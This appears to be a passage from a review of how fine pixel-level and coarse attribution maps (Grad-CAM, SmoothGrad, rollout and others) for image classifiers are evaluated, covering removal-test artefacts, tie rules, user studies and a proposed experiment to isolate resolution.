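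If a 224×224 photograph is divided into 80 superpixels, each has about 630 pixels. If the top superpixel lies mostly in the leaves and overlaps the bird by 63 pixels, Quantus counts a full hit, even though a pixel drawn at random from that superpixel would land on the bird only 10% of the time.

On a vision transformer, KernelSHAP had the highest pointing-game score, 96.1%, compared with 85.5% for a version of the paper's own method that averages maps over 50 altered copies of the photograph. That lead depended on the rule for ties, since KernelSHAP scored lower than the paper's method when the researchers broke ties by drawing a single pixel from each map's highest region. They also define a stricter version of the game that averages every map over the same grid before finding the highest cell, so that all the methods have a target of the same size.

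Ties affect deletion scores too. The 630 pixels of a superpixel have equal values, so the order in which they are deleted depends on the software. A random order scatters the deleted pixels, while a row-by-row order removes a growing block. Two laboratories using different software could therefore get different scores for the same map.

The pointing game measures agreement with an outline, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Jia and colleagues found that the two differed widely on the product photographs, where rollout overlapped the real defects more than any Grad-CAM map did but had the worst deletion score of the networks' own maps. Matching the resolution makes the pointing game fairer, but it still doesn't test what the network used.

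### Breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, come closer to comparing maps at one resolution. They converted every map to scores for the same image patches before testing it, then varied how they removed the patches. Their classifier was a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans by whether they show no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion.

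Three of their removal methods replace a patch with a constant, which can be far darker than anything in the scans ("black"), far brighter ("white") or equal to the scan's own minimum. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the transformer's attention calculations, so the network never receives an artificial patch. The table gives deletion scores.

| Map | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
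|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout is a version of rollout that uses gradients to explain a particular class. With black patches, no map differs much from a random one, but with attention masking the same maps beat random by 0.10 to 0.18. The black patches apparently disturbed the network so much that it hardly mattered which patches were blacked out, so a test with black patches alone would have wrongly suggested that every method in the table was poor.

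HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in all four columns, although it was designed to correct Grad-CAM's averaging. This is consistent with the two-cell example. HiResCAM's cells add up to the class score when the score is a weighted sum of the activations, but this classifier passes the features of each slice of the scan through a second transformer before the final decision, so its score is not such a sum. Grad-CAM's averaging may also have removed some noise from the gradients.

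Poolpol and colleagues also point out that ordinary attention rollout makes one map for all classes, while Grad-CAM makes one for the class in question. This extra information gives Grad-CAM an advantage in a test that follows that class's probability, so they made versions of the gradient-based maps that average over the three classes. The scores are for deletion with attention masking.

| Map | For one class | Averaged over classes |
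|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.413 |

Grad-CAM ranks above ordinary rollout when it explains one class, but falls below both rollout and HiResCAM when it doesn't. The averaged versions also use the absolute values of the gradients, so the loss of class information isn't the only change. Still, the table shows that the ranking can depend on what each map explains, even when all the maps use the same patches.

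The study used only one classifier, which was right on 57% of the 116 test scans. As the researchers say, a map can be faithful to a poor classifier, but the methods might rank differently on a better one.

### Applying every method at the same layer

Most comparisons of fine and coarse maps also compare different layers, because Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer and the pixel-level methods continue to the input. Gradient times input can separate the two comparisons because it works at any layer. At the last convolutional layer, it multiplies each activation by its gradient and sums the products across feature maps, which is the same computation as HiResCAM.

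In ResNet-50, the last-layer gradient is the same in every cell, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map, except that Grad-CAM removes negative totals. When Grad-CAM outscores gradient times input on that network, nearly all of the difference must therefore come from the choice of layer. The result is evidence that the last few steps back to the pixels add noise or lose information, not that Grad-CAM's formula is better.

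In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) made this comparison for several methods, applying each at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid and measured what share of a map's positive attribution fell on the photograph of the class it was meant to explain. In one version, they kept the photographs separate inside the network, so that each class score could depend on only one photograph and anything the map marked outside it was certainly wrong.

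The rankings changed with the layer. Integrated Gradients, for example, did poorly at the input but was competitive with Grad-CAM at the last layer. Smoothing some of the pixel-level maps also improved their scores considerably, as FORGrad's filter later did. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage in such tests comes from people usually applying it at the last layer.

This partly supports coarse maps, because several different formulas work better on the coarse grid. But the test again measures only location, in this case which photograph in the grid a map marks, so a method could pass it at the last layer without being able to separate the beak from the feathers.

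### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A test of resolution should use one network and one set of photographs, and explain the same class score or the same difference between two classes. It should start from a single attribution method, because changing the method changes more than the resolution. For example, the comparison of Grad-CAM with the 2021 method of Ruiz and colleagues changed the layer and the weighting as well as the resolution. For every map, the test should remove the same number of areas, of the same shape, and fill them in the same way. It should also use one rule for ties and a random baseline with areas of the same shape. No filling is neutral, so the test should be repeated with at least two kinds.

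One way to compare maps of different resolution is to average the pixel-level map over 32×32 blocks, as in the experiment proposed for the 2021 method, and to remove whole blocks in the order of their averages. Any coarse map can then be tested on equal terms. Averaging discards the detail inside each block, though, so the test can show that a coarse map locates regions as well as a fine one but not whether the detail is worth having.

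A researcher could test whether pixel-level detail affects the insertion score by shuffling the pixel scores within each block. The shuffled map would have the same resolution and the same set of scores as the original, and each block's average would be unchanged, so the same blocks would still count as important. Any difference between the two maps' insertion scores would come from how the pixel scores are arranged within the blocks.

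The two four-pixel classifiers from the argument for pixel-level detail show how this would work. Classifier A's pixels contribute +3, −2, +3 and −2, and each of B's contributes 0.5, so both average 0.5 over the region. Insertion starts from a black image, and the last column gives the average over all possible shuffles.

| Classifier | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels | Insertion area | Average area when shuffled |
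|---|---|---|---|
| A (stripes) | 0, 3, 6, 4, 2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| B (brightness) | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For A, the fine order carries information about the classifier that shuffling destroys, while for B, a single score for the region would have worked just as well. In a real photograph, shuffling would also break thin lines into separate specks, which would lengthen the artificial borders. A researcher could limit this by shuffling small clumps of pixels instead of single ones, but this would leave the detail inside the clumps untested.

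## What people can do with fine and coarse maps

Removal tests check whether a map ranks the right parts of a photograph highly, but they don't measure whether people learn anything from it. Researchers test that by giving people maps and a task, such as predicting a classifier's answers or spotting its mistakes.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online workers. Their main results come from 723 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each person completed three rounds. In each round, they studied five photographs with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, a map of each photograph. They then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new photographs without maps, because a map could give the label away.

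Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves into two plant families and seemed to rely on the veins or margins. The third often confused two species of fox. Each group of about 30 people saw only one kind of map, and a control group saw maps that marked eye-catching areas without using the classifier. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

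| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Eye-catching areas | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient (pixel-level) | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input (pixel-level) | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients (pixel-level) | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad (pixel-level) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion (coarse) | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
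| Grad-CAM (coarse) | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map on huskies and wolves. On leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all pixel-level methods, were significantly better than no map. No map helped on foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that cue size explains the difference between the first two tasks. The plain gradient breaks a large background into specks, so a viewer can't tell whether the cue is one big area or many small ones. Leaf veins are too fine for Grad-CAM's grid, which is consistent with the rule that a coarse map can separate two cues only if they lie in different cells.

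The evidence is much stronger for the background than for the leaves, where the plain gradient beat Grad-CAM by only 2.2 percentage points. With 30 people per group and 21 questions each, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2 points. The Grad-CAM group got 81.9% right in the first round, against 83.2% for the plain gradient, and finished sooner than any other group with a classifier's map. This is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that people needed more time to pick up the fine cues from coarse maps.

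Noise mattered as well as resolution. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient both score every pixel, yet their results on huskies and wolves differed by 8 points.

Colin and colleagues blame the fox result on a limit of all attribution maps, which show where to look but not what to look for. They used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the areas the maps highlighted for the two classes in each task. The more alike those areas looked, the less the maps helped. This supports the critics who want an explanation to name the cue, but there were only three tasks, and they differed in many other ways.

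Deletion scores did not predict which maps helped people. If anything, maps with better scores helped slightly less, so a good deletion score can't replace a user study.

### Judging whether a label is right

People who use a classifier often have to decide whether to accept its label. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave this task to 320 lay people. Everyone saw a photograph and the network's label and confidence, and most groups also saw a visual explanation. One group saw Grad-CAM maps, and another saw maps from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the area of a given size that best preserves the class score. A third group saw maps from a program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. A fourth saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

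Two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the photographs slightly to fool the network.

| Explanation | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM did about as well as a map that contained no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar photographs made people significantly less accurate. But when the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in ImageNet, people reached up to 88.8% accuracy with a map, compared with 84.8% with the classifier's confidence alone.

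None of these maps was finely detailed. Extremal Perturbation blurs its masks over about 20 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Nguyen and colleagues tried the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study but dropped them as too noisy to be useful. That counts against raw pixel-level maps, but it is an impression from a pilot and is little evidence about cleaner ones.

On the altered dog photographs, the maps tended to make people accept wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues note that the maps often marked a broad part of the dog's body without pinpointing a feature. The similar photographs, which showed the whole dog in full detail, also tended to make people accept wrong labels, so more detail in the maps might not have helped.

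*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people each. The studies compared Grad-CAM with BagNet, whose maps show the evidence from small patches, and with two networks that match parts of a photograph to stored examples. In the main task, people saw four maps of one photograph, each for a different label, and chose the one for the correct label. The researchers hid the label names, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

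| Photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, network right | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Birds, network wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| ImageNet, network right | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet, network wrong | 30.0% | 26.0% |

People did better with the coarser map when the network was right. When the network was wrong, which is when people most need help, they did about as well as guessing with either map. Each map explained a different network, so the difference in people's performance could come from the networks.

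BagNet's results show that an exact map can still be hard to use. A BagNet picks the class whose map contains the most evidence, so in principle anyone can read its answer off the four maps. But when Kim and colleagues asked people which label the network had chosen for a bird, they answered correctly only 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the maps looked too similar.

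In another task, people saw a single map and judged whether the label was correct. They accepted 67.2% of the wrong bird labels with Grad-CAM and 57.6% with BagNet. On ImageNet, they accepted 55.2% of the wrong labels with Grad-CAM and 64.4% with BagNet. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts and for hiding some of the numbers a network uses, but these objections mainly concern the networks with stored examples.

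Newer classifiers that match pictures to phrases, such as CLIP, can make wrong labels look convincing for another reason. CLIP represents each phrase as a list of numbers, and the lists for different classes overlap. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, show that if a map depends linearly on the phrase, then

map for "cat" = cos θ × map for "dog" + a remainder

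where θ is the angle between the two lists. The average cosine between pairs of ImageNet class names was 0.59. With that value, the "cat" map of a photograph containing only a dog would include 59% of the "dog" map. Someone checking the label "cat" would see a highlighted animal and might accept it. A finer map would only give the dog a sharper outline. Bilgiç and colleagues instead remove the part that the phrases share before making the map.

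### Finding an unknown shortcut

An engineer might receive a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people discover such shortcuts. In their user study, 200 people examined dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. The researchers told one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives median ratings.

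| Explanation | Uninformed, normal network | Uninformed, shortcut | Informed, normal network | Informed, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (pixel-level) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (importance of a named concept) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the informed people who used TCAV rejected the faulty network. SmoothGrad may have raised some doubt, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3 even among uninformed people. But 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop a hospital from using the network.

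Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps by computer, using four pixel-level methods on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs. When the picture contained the tag, the maps marked it reasonably well, but they often did so even for normal networks, which didn't rely on it. Guided Backpropagation was the best at marking the tag when the network used it, but it also came closest to wrongly suggesting that a normal network relied on it. That fits the method's resemblance to an edge detector, because a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it. No method reliably revealed a shortcut based on background blur.

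The study included no coarse maps, so it can't show whether they would raise fewer false alarms. If the engineer looks only at X-rays without the tag, no map can mark it at any resolution. Lapuschkin and colleagues could discover the copyright tag on the horse photographs because it was in the pictures they examined. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more hopefully that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing all kinds of explanation on this task, but a person would still have to notice what the explanation reveals.

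### Agreement with radiologists

Hospitals might prefer to judge maps against experts, as Saporta and colleagues did in a 2022 benchmark of seven attribution methods on chest X-rays. Dowling, Porubcin and Czajka (2025) report in *AutoSIGHT* that Grad-CAM located disease better than the other six methods, but all seven did quite poorly against the experts.

This result measures how well the map agrees with experts, not how faithfully it describes the network. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network may use different features than people do. A low score could therefore mean that the map is wrong about the network or that the network relies on the wrong part of the image. Either would be a good reason not to use the map to show a doctor where the disease is.

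Resolution can also limit such a score. If a 20-by-20-pixel lesion lies inside a 32-by-32-pixel cell and a coarse map marks exactly that cell, the lesion fills only 400 of the 1,024 marked pixels, an overlap of 39%. Under a stricter threshold, the map would count as a miss even though it marks the right cell.

### Planted triggers

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' outlines by deciding in advance what the network will use. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted trojans, triggers that make a network give a particular wrong answer. They pasted small pictures into about one in 3,000 training photographs and changed the labels. Afterwards, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

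Casper and colleagues then used 16 attribution methods on two networks to make maps of photographs containing such a patch, and correlated each map with the area the patch covered. Most methods did little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector. The test was easier than real use, because a user wouldn't usually have photographs that contained the trigger.

The ground truth is better than in the X-ray benchmark because the researchers know that the patch causes the label. But they don't know which part of the patch the network responds to, which affects the comparison of fine and coarse maps. A patch 64 pixels wide usually touches nine cells of a 7×7 grid. The correlations below assume maps that mark some pixels fully and leave the rest blank.

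| Area marked | Correlation with the patch |
|---|---|
| The whole patch and nothing else | 1.00 |
| All nine cells that the patch touches | 0.63 |
| Only a quarter of the patch, such as the smiley's eyes | 0.48 |

If the network uses only the eyes, the third map is the most faithful but scores lowest. A low correlation alone therefore can't show that a map missed the cue, though the benchmark can identify maps that missed the patch altogether.

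Casper and colleagues had more success with methods that construct new images that make the classifier give a chosen answer. These methods don't need a photograph containing the trigger, which removes the main obstacle in the engineer's case. They too left much room for improvement.

### Preferring a map and performing better with it

People often like explanations that don't help them. Participants in *HIVE* said they would choose a network without explanations over one with explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, with the larger margin for riskier uses. On average, they rated their own understanding 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores.

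People who tested MorphoSHAP preferred its heatmaps to Grad-CAM maps, even though the Grad-CAM maps had helped them slightly more. The students in Bhusal and colleagues' study put more trust in maps from less accurate networks. High ratings for a clear map are therefore poor evidence that it improves decisions.

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a bird classifier, including a heatmap with a slider that let them choose how much detail to see by growing or shrinking the marked area. Half of the participants said that such filters made explanations less overwhelming, but ratings of how well people understood the model didn't differ significantly between the interactive and fixed versions. People found the version that let them edit the bird and watch the explanation change the hardest to use, and half found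 it overwhelming, but six used the edits to correct a misreading of a fixed explanation.

The slider changes the marked area, not the size of the scored units, so this study doesn't test resolution either. Because the explanations were mock-ups, it also can't show whether the added control helps people understand a real network.

### Testing resolution alone

The user studies that measured performance all changed something besides resolution, or didn't compare resolutions at all.

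| Study | Maps | Obstacle to isolating resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | Four pixel-level, two coarse | Formula, layer and noise also differed |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Coarse or smooth only | No pixel-level maps after the pilot |
| Kim and colleagues | Grad-CAM and the finer BagNet | The networks differed |
| Adebayo and colleagues | One pixel-level method | No coarse maps |

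A better experiment would start from one set of pixel scores, such as a SmoothGrad map, and show it at different resolutions. It could use two bird classifiers of the same design, one trained to rely on the stripes across a wing band and the other on the band's colour. Editing each cue separately would confirm which one each classifier used. Both cues would fit in one 32-pixel cell, since the case for pixel-level detail is strongest for cues that small.

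One group would see maps of the original scores, a second would see the scores averaged over 32×32 blocks, and a third would see them shuffled within each block, as in the removal tests proposed earlier. A fourth group would see no maps. All the maps would use the same colours. As in Colin and colleagues' study, people would learn from examples and then predict the classifier's answers without seeing maps. The test photographs would include birds with only the stripes and birds with only the colour.

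If people predicted better with the original map than with the averaged one, the added detail would have helped them. If they did just as well with the shuffled map as with the original, the improvement couldn't have come from seeing the stripes. A second pair of classifiers, relying on the background or on the whole bird, would show whether the same detail hinders people when the cues are large. Detecting a difference as small as the 2.2 points in the leaf task would take more than 200 people per group, even if everyone were equally good at the task.
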